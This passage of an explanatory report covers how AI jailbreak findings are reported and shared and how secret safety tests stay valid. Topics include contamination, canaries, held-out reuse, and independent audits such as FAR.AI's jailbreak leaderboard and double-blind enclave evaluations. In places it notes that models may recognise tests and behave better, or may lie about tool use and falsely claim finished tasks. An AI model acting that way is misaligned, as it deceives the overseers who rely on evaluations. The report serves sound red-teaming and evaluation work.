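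After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, the team built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one submission into a standard report for every organisation the flaw affects. It requires answers to six questions and asks others only where relevant. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. Reports can go to CERT/CC, which could then coordinate repairs and timing as it does for software. Two of the paper's authors work at CERT. When the tool launched in July 2026, however, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

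A report of a biased answer or a privacy bug is better suited to wide sharing than a report of a working jailbreak. FLARE-AI preselects the developers, coordinators and databases that will receive a report, based on what it describes, and lets the reporter change the selection. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and some incident databases exist to inform the public. Someone reporting a dangerous exploit should probably send it only to the affected developers and a coordinator at first, and submit it to databases after the flaw is fixed.

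Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak by a common standard and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would pay the researcher from a fund supported by the developers and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are. Developers would no longer grade jailbreaks of their own models, and they would face a deadline they don't control. But the clearinghouse would hold many working attacks on many models, so a break-in there could do more damage than a leak from any single company.

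### Telling governments

In the June settlement, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. It will share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently, and give the government its threat reports before publication. It also promised to join a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that the president had ordered on 2 June. The White House launched a clearinghouse for software flaws in July, as Moussouris notes. Its job is to coordinate scanning, check findings and prioritize repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure, so it doesn't replace a system for grading jailbreaks.

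Early notice lets a government warn hospitals or power companies and compare reports from several developers. But the Fable 5 order gave developers a reason to be wary of giving it, because it showed that a company could lose its main product overnight over a jailbreak report. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers don't cooperate. That threat may encourage developers to share models before release, but it may also discourage them from volunteering bad news afterwards, especially about misuse that only they can see.

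Clear rules would reduce that conflict. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner called for a law setting out how the government tests and approves the most capable models. Anthropic also wants the power to block unsafe releases to come from a statute. For jailbreaks, such a law could specify who checks the evidence, how severe a finding must be before the government intervenes, and how long the developer has to respond. It could also limit what developers hand over. To assess a jailbreak, officials need the exploit, a list of affected models and evidence of how attackers have used it, but they seldom need the private conversation in which the developer found it.

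## Do secret test sets keep their value?

A developer that shares an exploit with other companies and governments gives up some control over a test it may want to reuse. Secrecy protects the test from only some of the ways it can lose its value.

Suppose the quiz company has 500 test cases for its chatbot. If the cases get into the chatbot's training data, it may pass because it has memorised them, a problem called contamination. Even if staff never see the cases, they can keep adjusting the chatbot until its score improves, which may fit it to those 500 cases without making it safer with other messages. Players can also switch to tricks the cases don't cover. Finally, the chatbot may recognise the test and behave better than it usually does.

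Secrecy prevents contamination as long as nobody copies or logs the cases. It can't stop staff from tuning to the score, so the company also has to limit how often they see the score. Secrecy doesn't help the test set keep up with new tricks, because a secret case becomes outdated as fast as a public one. It does make a test slightly harder for a model to recognise, since the model can't have memorised wording it has never seen, but the model can still recognise the style of a test.

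### Comparing public tests with fresh ones

The usual check for contamination compares a model's score on a public test with its score on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of math problems, using a newly written set called GSM1k. Yi-6B-Chat, a small model, had the largest drop, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. Some other model families scored about the same on both sets.

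Studies of safety tests report much larger drops, but their new prompts are less closely matched to the old ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, the classifier Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with more than a third of the public ones. That difference alone lowers the score of a classifier that lets most prompts through. ShieldGemma-9B, for example, passed 96% of harmless prompts and caught only 32% of harmful ones, so the change in the mix of prompts accounts for most of its 28-point drop.

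The mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because it scored about 91% on harmless prompts too. But harmful requests in the new prompts were often hidden in a business or research setting, while many in the public prompts were explicit. Qwen3Guard may simply be bad at detecting disguised requests, and the paper acknowledges that it can't prove contamination.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap. A small detector called protectai-v2 scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts new to it. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. However, protectai-v2 looks for attempts to manipulate a model, and the 200 prompts were plainly worded requests, so it may have failed because they weren't the kind of prompt it is meant to detect.

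In *SSP-Bench* (2026), five widely used models, including Gemini 3 and Grok 4, scored at least 93% on a fixed safety leaderboard but refused fewer than 70% of newly generated harmful prompts. The two scores measured different things, because the leaderboard averaged seven tests of whether a model refuses with two tests of whether a classifier flags its output. None of these three studies can separate contamination from other causes.

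### Planting a leak

A more direct method is to deliberately leak test questions into a model's training data and measure the effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six public tests. That model averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples.

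In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) also tested whether rewording the questions removes the advantage. They trained four models on the exact wording of 100 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked problems, relative to problems that hadn't leaked, and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the originals with the paraphrases would therefore reveal only 6 of the 25 points. It would miss about 76% of the gain, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 113%.

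This makes reassuring results from such comparisons hard to interpret. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on mathematics and science questions and found no sign that the models did better on the public wording than on paraphrases. But their threshold for flagging a problem would detect a real ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits, and in even fewer if part of the advantage carried over to the paraphrases.

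Rewording a leaked misuse test doesn't make it reliable again, and if one variant of an attack leaks, the others written from the same case are suspect too. The size of this effect may differ between misuse tests and mathematics problems, because a mathematics problem has one answer to memorise, while the right response to most misuse tests is a refusal. The carry-over is also partly welcome, since a model that has learned to refuse paraphrases of a known attack is safer against that attack. Developers can still use the leaked case to check whether the fix for that attack works, but not to judge how the model will treat attacks it hasn't seen.

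Other methods look for traces of memorised text. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid answer options from multiple-choice questions and asked three leading models to fill them in. The models succeeded much more often on older public tests than on newly generated ones. This method suits few misuse tests, because few have answer options to hide. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, every detector looks for past contamination and none can show that a test will stay clean. A model with web access may also find the answers to a published test while taking it, even if it never trained on that test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites research on this "search-time data contamination".

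### Marker strings

A publisher can make leaks easier to trace by adding a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, to every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on something that contained it.

If someone copies a prompt without its marker string, developers can't use the marker to filter the prompt out of training data or to check whether a model trained on it. Developers also have to choose to filter, and a model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the test. The marker should be in the test file but outside the prompts, or the model may learn to associate the string with being tested. According to Opoku and Banahene, Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that rephrased or translated questions get past filters that search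 for the test's own wording.

Random answers can provide stronger evidence that a model has seen a test. Suppose a publisher adds eight multiple-choice questions with ten options each and picks the "correct" answers at random. A model that has never seen the test would match four or more of them only about 0.5% of the time. A misuse test has no answers to randomize, but its writer could include an invented company with an invented founder and later ask models who founded it.

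### How tuning flatters a score

Even a test that never leaks gives a noisy result. Suppose the quiz chatbot's true failure rate is *p* = 4%. On *n* = 500 independent cases it will fail about 20 times, with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.04 × 0.96/500) ≈ 0.0088,

or 0.88 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would give a failure rate between 2.3% and 5.7%.

Now suppose staff build 20 versions of the chatbot that are all equally safe, test each one on the 500 cases and keep the version with the best score. On average the winner will have about 12 failures, or 2.5%. With 100 versions, it will have about 10 failures, or 2.0%. The company would think it had halved the failure rate, but a fresh set of cases would show 4% again. (The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Versions that tend to fail on the same cases would produce a smaller illusion.)

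If staff choose all *k* versions before testing any, the company can allow for this. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit on the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε:

Pr(some error > ε) ≤ 2*k* e<sup>−2ε²*n*</sup>.

At 95% confidence with 500 cases, the limit allows an error of 6.1 points for one version and 9.1 points for 100 versions. Both figures are larger than the sampling error above because the formula has to hold for any failure rate. The allowed error grows very slowly with the number of versions *k*, in proportion to √(ln *k*).

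The formula no longer applies when staff use each score to decide what to try next. They might make many small changes, keep those that improved the score and combine them. Each change they kept raised the score partly by luck on these particular cases, and the luck adds up. In the worst case, the error grows with √*k*, so a hundredfold increase in the number of tests multiplies it by ten. The error can be smaller in practice. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in submissions to a real machine-learning competition.

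One remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This stops competitors from learning from small random differences, but it suits a competition better than a safety test because it hides worse results. If the best failure rate so far was 4% and a new chatbot failed 8% of the time, the Ladder would still show 4%.

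### A reusable held-out set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method that does report bad news. A held-out set consists of cases that developers keep out of training and day-to-day development. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls access to it:

1. Staff ask for a measurement, such as a version's failure rate, and the algorithm calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set.
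2. If the two figures are close, the algorithm returns the training figure. Staff learn almost nothing about the held-out cases.
3. If the figures differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm returns the held-out figure with some random noise and subtracts one from a budget, *B*.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the comparison, a technique from differential privacy that here protects test cases instead of people. If no single case can change the answers much, staff can't fit a model to individual cases.

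For *m* questions, with every answer within τ of the truth at confidence 1 − β, the held-out set needs a size of the order of

(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}.

Because *m* appears only inside a logarithm, staff can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

A small misuse test has too few cases for that guarantee. Suppose the company wants to ask 100 questions, with a budget of 5, and get answers within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. With the constants in the published theorem, it would need about 6.9 million cases. The theorem covers the worst case, so the method may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't prove that a 500-case test is safe to reuse.

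Revealing less can still help when a test set is small. Dwork and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule that gives only yes-or-no answers. Suppose the company asks only whether each release passes, and retires the set after the third fail. Before the twelfth check, staff have seen eleven answers with at most two fails, and there are only 67 such sequences. If a version chosen without any feedback had a 0.1% chance of a misleading result, feedback could raise that chance at most 67-fold, to 6.7%. Revealing exact scores would allow far more sequences, so the guarantee would be much weaker.

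### Who sees the prompts?

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops industry benchmarks. Version 1.0 has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, spread evenly over 12 kinds of hazard. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set and ask for the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set secret. It also withholds details of the models that grade the replies, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter replies and get a perfect score.

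MLCommons also limits tuning to its test. It doesn't test systems on demand, and it may permanently ban a system whose developer has tuned it to refuse the test's topics selectively. It holds prompts in reserve so that it can add new ones and compare scores on old and new prompts. It didn't add marker strings or search the internet for leaked prompts.

The practice and official sets are random draws from one pool, so a model that has seen neither should score about the same on both. At a failure rate of 4%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25 percentage points, so a gap of one point would be clear evidence of a problem. But suppliers could write several variants of one idea, provided they were "not essentially the same prompt", and a random draw can put one variant in the practice set and another in the official set. Training on the practice variant might then improve both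 scores and keep the gap small.

For its jailbreak test, MLCommons took prompts from the practice set but kept the attacks secret (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). The team won't name the papers the attacks came from, though it describes the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems. It tested only models with downloadable weights, in many cases through companies that host them. It planned to use hidden prompts as well in version 1.0.

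For the most dangerous subjects, the replies need as much protection as the prompts. Researchers can control who gets Brown and colleagues' biology questions by approving outside users, but a correct answer may itself be hazardous. Goel and colleagues suggest the Frontier Model Forum's work on tiered reporting for biological safety tests as a possible template for reporting jailbreak results.

| Test | Who sees the prompts | Who sees the replies | Can the API provider log the prompts? |
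|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate practice set | The public for 10%, others on request | Whoever runs it | Yes |
| AILuminate official set | MLCommons, and suppliers for the prompts they wrote | MLCommons | Yes, if the test uses the provider's servers |
| MLCommons jailbreak test, v0.5 | MLCommons for the full attacks | MLCommons | The hosting company can |
| Access-controlled biology questions | Approved researchers | Those researchers | Yes, for hosted models |
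| Rotating secret set | Its keeper, until each batch retires | Its keeper | Yes, but new batches replace logged ones |
| Third party testing downloaded weights on its own computers | The third party | The third party | No API is involved |

Logging is a particular problem for misuse tests because a secret jailbreak, unlike a secret mathematics problem, looks like the attacks that a developer's monitoring is meant to find. Anthropic's consumer terms let it train safeguards on flagged conversations, so prompts that a tester sends from an ordinary account could end up in a safeguard classifier's training data without anyone intending to cheat.

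Testers can ask the provider for zero data retention or for a written promise not to train on data from their accounts. If they can download the model, they can run it themselves so that the provider never sees the prompts. If none of these is possible, they should assume the provider has seen each prompt once they have used it.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct mistakes in a test they can't read. If 10 of the quiz company's 500 cases wrongly count a harmless reply as a failure, a perfect chatbot would appear to fail 2% of the time. Golchin and Wetter could find the near-duplicates in AdvBench only because it was public. *SSP-Bench* could show that a leaderboard mixed incompatible tests because its parts were known. It also found the same problem in a second public benchmark, HELM Safety.

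MLCommons reported that 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack in its jailbreak test. All but one of the attack methods cut at least one model's safety score by more than 30 points, while the weakest had almost no effect. A different selection of attacks could therefore have produced quite different results, and because the selection is hidden, outsiders can't judge whether it was reasonable.

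The grader made many mistakes too, with a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If these are the shares of harmful and acceptable replies that it misjudged, a model that truly failed 4% of the time would appear to fail about 32% of the time. Using the same grader with and without attacks makes comparisons more useful, but it may not err equally often in both conditions. Because MLCommons published these rates, readers can discount the scores even without seeing the prompts.

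Secrecy also makes results hard to reproduce and prevents other developers from fixing the weaknesses a test reveals. In February 2026 MLCommons released a classification of jailbreak methods, aiming to build attacks that others can audit and regenerate. If a test's keeper published the rules for making cases but kept the cases secret, another team could build a comparable test. Developers could also use those rules to prepare, so the keeper would still need new attack methods from time to time. A sensible way to catch errors is to have a few experts who don't work on the model review the hidden cases and their grading rules before first use. Other developers can work with a practice set or receive particular attacks privately.

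### Dividing the cases

The size of the sealed set, which staff use only for release decisions, should depend on the smallest change the developer needs to detect. Suppose a new model halves a 4% failure rate. If the developer tests the old and new models on separate samples of 500 cases each, it has about a 46% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,140 cases per model. Testing both models on the same cases usually reduces the number needed, because neither model can get an easier set by chance.

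A developer with 2,000 cases from separate attacks might therefore divide them like this:

| Group | Starting size | Who uses it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public examples | 50 | Anyone | Showing what the test measures and how grading works |
| Development set | 750 | Staff who build models and classifiers | Finding and fixing weaknesses |
| Sealed set | 1,200 | A separate testing team | Checking releases, with few results reported |
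| Retired cases | 0 | Depends on the danger | Checking that old weaknesses haven't returned |

Public examples should have harmless payloads and no working exploits. All variants of one attack stay in one group, so a developer with only 200 separate attacks can't reach 1,200 by writing variants. It should report the wider uncertainty instead.

Sealed cases can move into the development set but should never move back. If the sealed set holds 1,200 cases and the testing team replaces the oldest 300 every three months, no case stays sealed for more than a year. The team can compare results on the remaining 900 with the previous quarter's, and use the 300 new cases to check whether the model does worse on attacks it can't have seen.

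If a sealed case leaks, the team should retire it and its variants early. A retired case may still be dangerous or identify someone. The developer should keep such cases restricted and delete them when it no longer has a good reason to retain them.

Dividing attacks between a sealed test set and training conflicts with the need to repair weaknesses quickly. New attacks make the best sealed cases, but they also most urgently need to go into training. The developer shouldn't leave users exposed to a working attack to preserve a test, so urgent cases have to go to the people fixing the weakness. The sealed set will then contain too few of the most serious attacks. The developer can partly correct this by sealing examples of the same kind of harm that are found later and independently, if those don't also need urgent repair.

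## How can outsiders check a test they may not see?

A developer that builds a secret test from its own logs chooses the cases, grades the replies and reports the score. For example, OpenAI says it uses regression tests to make sure GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing. To check that, an outsider would need to know which jailbreaks OpenAI included, what it counted as a failure, and whether it tested the same system its customers use.

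In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that companies shouldn't "check their own homework" on safety and security. He started AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote independent audits. But an auditor can't simply publish a company's test material when it contains private conversations and working attacks.

### Public conversations

Outsiders can instead test the model on conversations that are already public. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after agreeing to the release of their de-identified chats.

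In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether these old chats could stand in for OpenAI's private traffic. They ran OpenAI's deployment simulation on about 100,000 of the chats with five newer models, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in real use.

The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and their correlation with the real rates was 0.65. A behaviour that occurs 30 times in 100,000 replies might therefore get an estimate of 10 or 90. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11. An outsider could use WildChat to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to confirm a developer's claim to have halved a failure rate.

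Six of the categories, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, are closely tied to agent work. Errors in these were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat has little agent work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

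Anyone can repeat the WildChat half of this comparison, but only OpenAI has the real rates. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's figures to judge how reliable WildChat is. Other developers could publish the same comparison for their own models, which would show whether the threefold error is typical.

The team also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with o3 and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges may share a bias.

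WildChat has a more basic weakness as a source for studying misuse of deployed AI. Its users knew that researchers would release their conversations, so someone running a fraud would have good reason to use another service.

### Public incidents

News reports and incident databases are another source of real cases. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and found 68 in which a chatbot misbehaved and enough of the conversation was public to use. They paired each conversation with a version that kept the user's messages but made the chatbot's replies harmless. They then ran both sets through ten moderation systems and three general-purpose models acting as moderators. The table shows some of the results.

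| System | Harmful conversations flagged, of 68 | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard flagged 35 of the 68 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 51%. The paper reports 40%, which is actually the share of flagged conversations that were harmless. Readers can correct this because the paper also prints the counts, but they couldn't if a developer published only a percentage.

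The comparison also favours filters that couldn't process a whole conversation. They were given both sides of the harmful versions but only the chatbot's side of the corrected ones, so a filter that flagged the user's question would get credit for catching the harmful version without risking a false alarm on the corrected one.

*RealHarm* covers a different problem from most of the misuse that developers find in their logs. Its cases are failures that hurt the company running the chatbot, usually by damaging its reputation. Misinformation is the most common kind, and deliberate abuse caused only 15% of the incidents, so a low detection rate may partly mean that a filter wasn't built to check facts. The set includes only incidents that somebody noticed and publicised, and 64 of the 68 conversations are in English. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using it as a quantitative benchmark.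 It is more useful as a source of examples that everyone can read and argue about.

### Forecasts on the record

A developer can also publish a prediction before release and the outcome afterwards, so that outsiders can compare them and it is harder to select favourable results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading lab tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best score. If the lab had said beforehand which version it would report, outsiders would have noticed a switch to a higher-scoring one.

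Registration can also lead researchers to report unwelcome results. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would beat the no-change assumption, and then had to report that their evidence didn't support it.

But the developer still grades both the forecast and the outcome. If its grader misses half of all harmful replies and the true rate is 20 in 100,000, the grader will find about 10 in the simulation and 10 after release, and the forecast will look accurate. An accurate forecast shows that the developer can predict its own measurements, but someone else has to check that those measurements are right.

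The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of a secret test's cases and grading rules before testing. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The hash reveals nothing useful about a large file, but an auditor who later sees the test can use it to confirm that nobody altered the test after the results came in.

### Government testers

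Governments can test a model without relying on the developer's cases. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes working with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. The companies take part voluntarily. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that the companies also reported working with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, in October 2025. It adds that AISI had described developers giving testers deep access to their systems.

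In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his AISI team broke every system it tested from the leading developers, but that the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Reporting the effort a jailbreak took is more informative than reporting only that one exists, because the team found jailbreaks both times.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* shows how a developer could use such a measurement to decide whether to release a model. Red teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer combines that estimate with evidence about what the model can do and who might misuse it, then calculates whether the remaining risk is below a limit set in advance. After release, continued testing or a bounty programme shows whether jailbreaks are getting easier.

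Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse a model, and a jailbreak takes seven hours to find. Five will succeed if 5% of them would keep trying that long, or ten if 10% would. Outsiders can dispute the guess about persistence without seeing the jailbreak, so this part of the argument is easy to make public.

Some government tests measure a model's hacking ability rather than its safeguards. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. That result helps show how much damage a jailbroken model could do, but not how hard the model is to jailbreak. Testers also need to specify what they tested. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes a model from a system that adds safety filters, a user interface and other components.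 Fable 5.1's safeguard scores depended on its system prompt, so results for the model alone may not apply to the product customers use.

Voluntary testing gives the public limited assurance if the testers don't publish their findings. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic itself announced that CAISI viewed its safeguards favourably. A statement from CAISI giving the number of attacks tried and the hours spent would have been better evidence.

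### A public price for jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, publishes its results. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models in June and July 2026 with attacks assembled mostly from publicly known techniques. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

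To save money, the team tried every combination on 8 requests in each area, retested the promising ones on 24 more, and ran those that remained on the full 72. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
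| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

These figures show a large difference between developers that no company's report on its own model could have revealed. The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

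*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because finding no successful attacks does not show that none exist. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 could still work. The team also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards.

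The automatic grader probably made the counts too low. FAR.AI's red teamers labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the grader missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed ones. Suppose those rates apply evenly. If a jailbreak truly works on a share *p* of requests, the grader will record

0.764*p* + 0.023(1 − *p*).

For this to reach 75%, *p* has to be about 98%. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually not be counted. The ranking is more reliable than the counts because the gaps are so large. However, the team had few successful attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to check the grader against, so it has less evidence about how many the grader missed on those models.

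Publishing the method also lets readers check public claims about the results. FAR.AI claimed in its announcement that $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". But the technical report defines that price as the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and it reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Timm and colleagues published their work without details that could help attackers. They gave the full version to the developers before publication and offer it to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers on request. This lets people whom FAR.AI considers qualified check the work.

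Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes each model's score but keeps its test cases private. On its chemical weapons test, a single attack succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. On its biological weapons test, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. Readers who distrust the developers can use these scores instead of the developers' own, but they have to trust Gray Swan's choice of cases.

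### Hiding both the test and the model

A tester can keep its prompts secret by running the model on its own computers, but the developer must then hand over a copy of the model and risk losing its most valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* describes how to protect both sides with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

The process has four main steps:

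1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. The chip produces a signed record of the software running inside, and each side checks it against the software they agreed on.
2. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. It may hide trade secrets in its own code, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that can't send data out.
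4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried an early version with AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing a secret. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial with real secrets. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that MLCommons had never run on any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights.

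The trial shows that the arrangement can work, but its guarantee was weaker than the design allows. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against them. In the trial, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and ran the service that verified the enclave's signed record. Some of Google's code was too hard to replace with open software in time, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it but agreed to proceed. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Using a separate verifier and a cloud company with no stake in the result would remove much of the problem created by Google's overlapping roles.

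The trial used a small model on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5% and consider legal agreements and code review the greater obstacle. They report no safety scores for Gemini, so the public learned that a secret test took place but not how the model performed.

An enclave also can't show that customers get the model that was tested, or that the developer's classifiers and account monitoring work. In the dating-app case, a double-blind test of the model would have left out account monitoring, the safeguard that mattered most.

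### Does someone have to read the raw cases?

None of these arrangements shows whether a developer's own test is fair. A secret test can contain mislabelled cases and near-duplicates, or include only attacks the developer has already fixed. A critic can reasonably insist that someone outside the company read the cases.

Developers say that the cases are too private and too dangerous to share. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both the developer's secrets and the tester's. These are good reasons not to publish the cases, but a few independent reviewers could still read some of them on the developer's premises, with personal details removed.

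The reviewers wouldn't need to read every case. If 5% of a test's cases have the wrong label, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers should draw the sample themselves, since a developer that picked the 60 cases could avoid its own mistakes. They should also sample confirmed cases of misuse that the developer left out of the test. If the model fails on 4% of the cases in the test and 12% of those left out, the developer's selection has made the model look safer than it is.

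Software can do some of this work without showing anyone the conversations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers analysed the video platform Dailymotion's private data without seeing it. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, an outside evaluator searched a privately hosted dataset for information about three biological agents. A similar system could count how many confirmed cases a developer turned into tests, or how many near-duplicates a test contains. It couldn't reliably determine whether a disputed request was harmful, so the reviewers would still have to read some cases.

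The developer's case files also omit any misuse it never detected. With the developer's advance consent, reviewers could stage misuse themselves, using harmless substitutes for dangerous requests and ordinary accounts unknown to the monitoring staff. If they staged 40 operations and only 10 later appeared in the case files, even a fair selection from those files would leave out most misuse of that kind.
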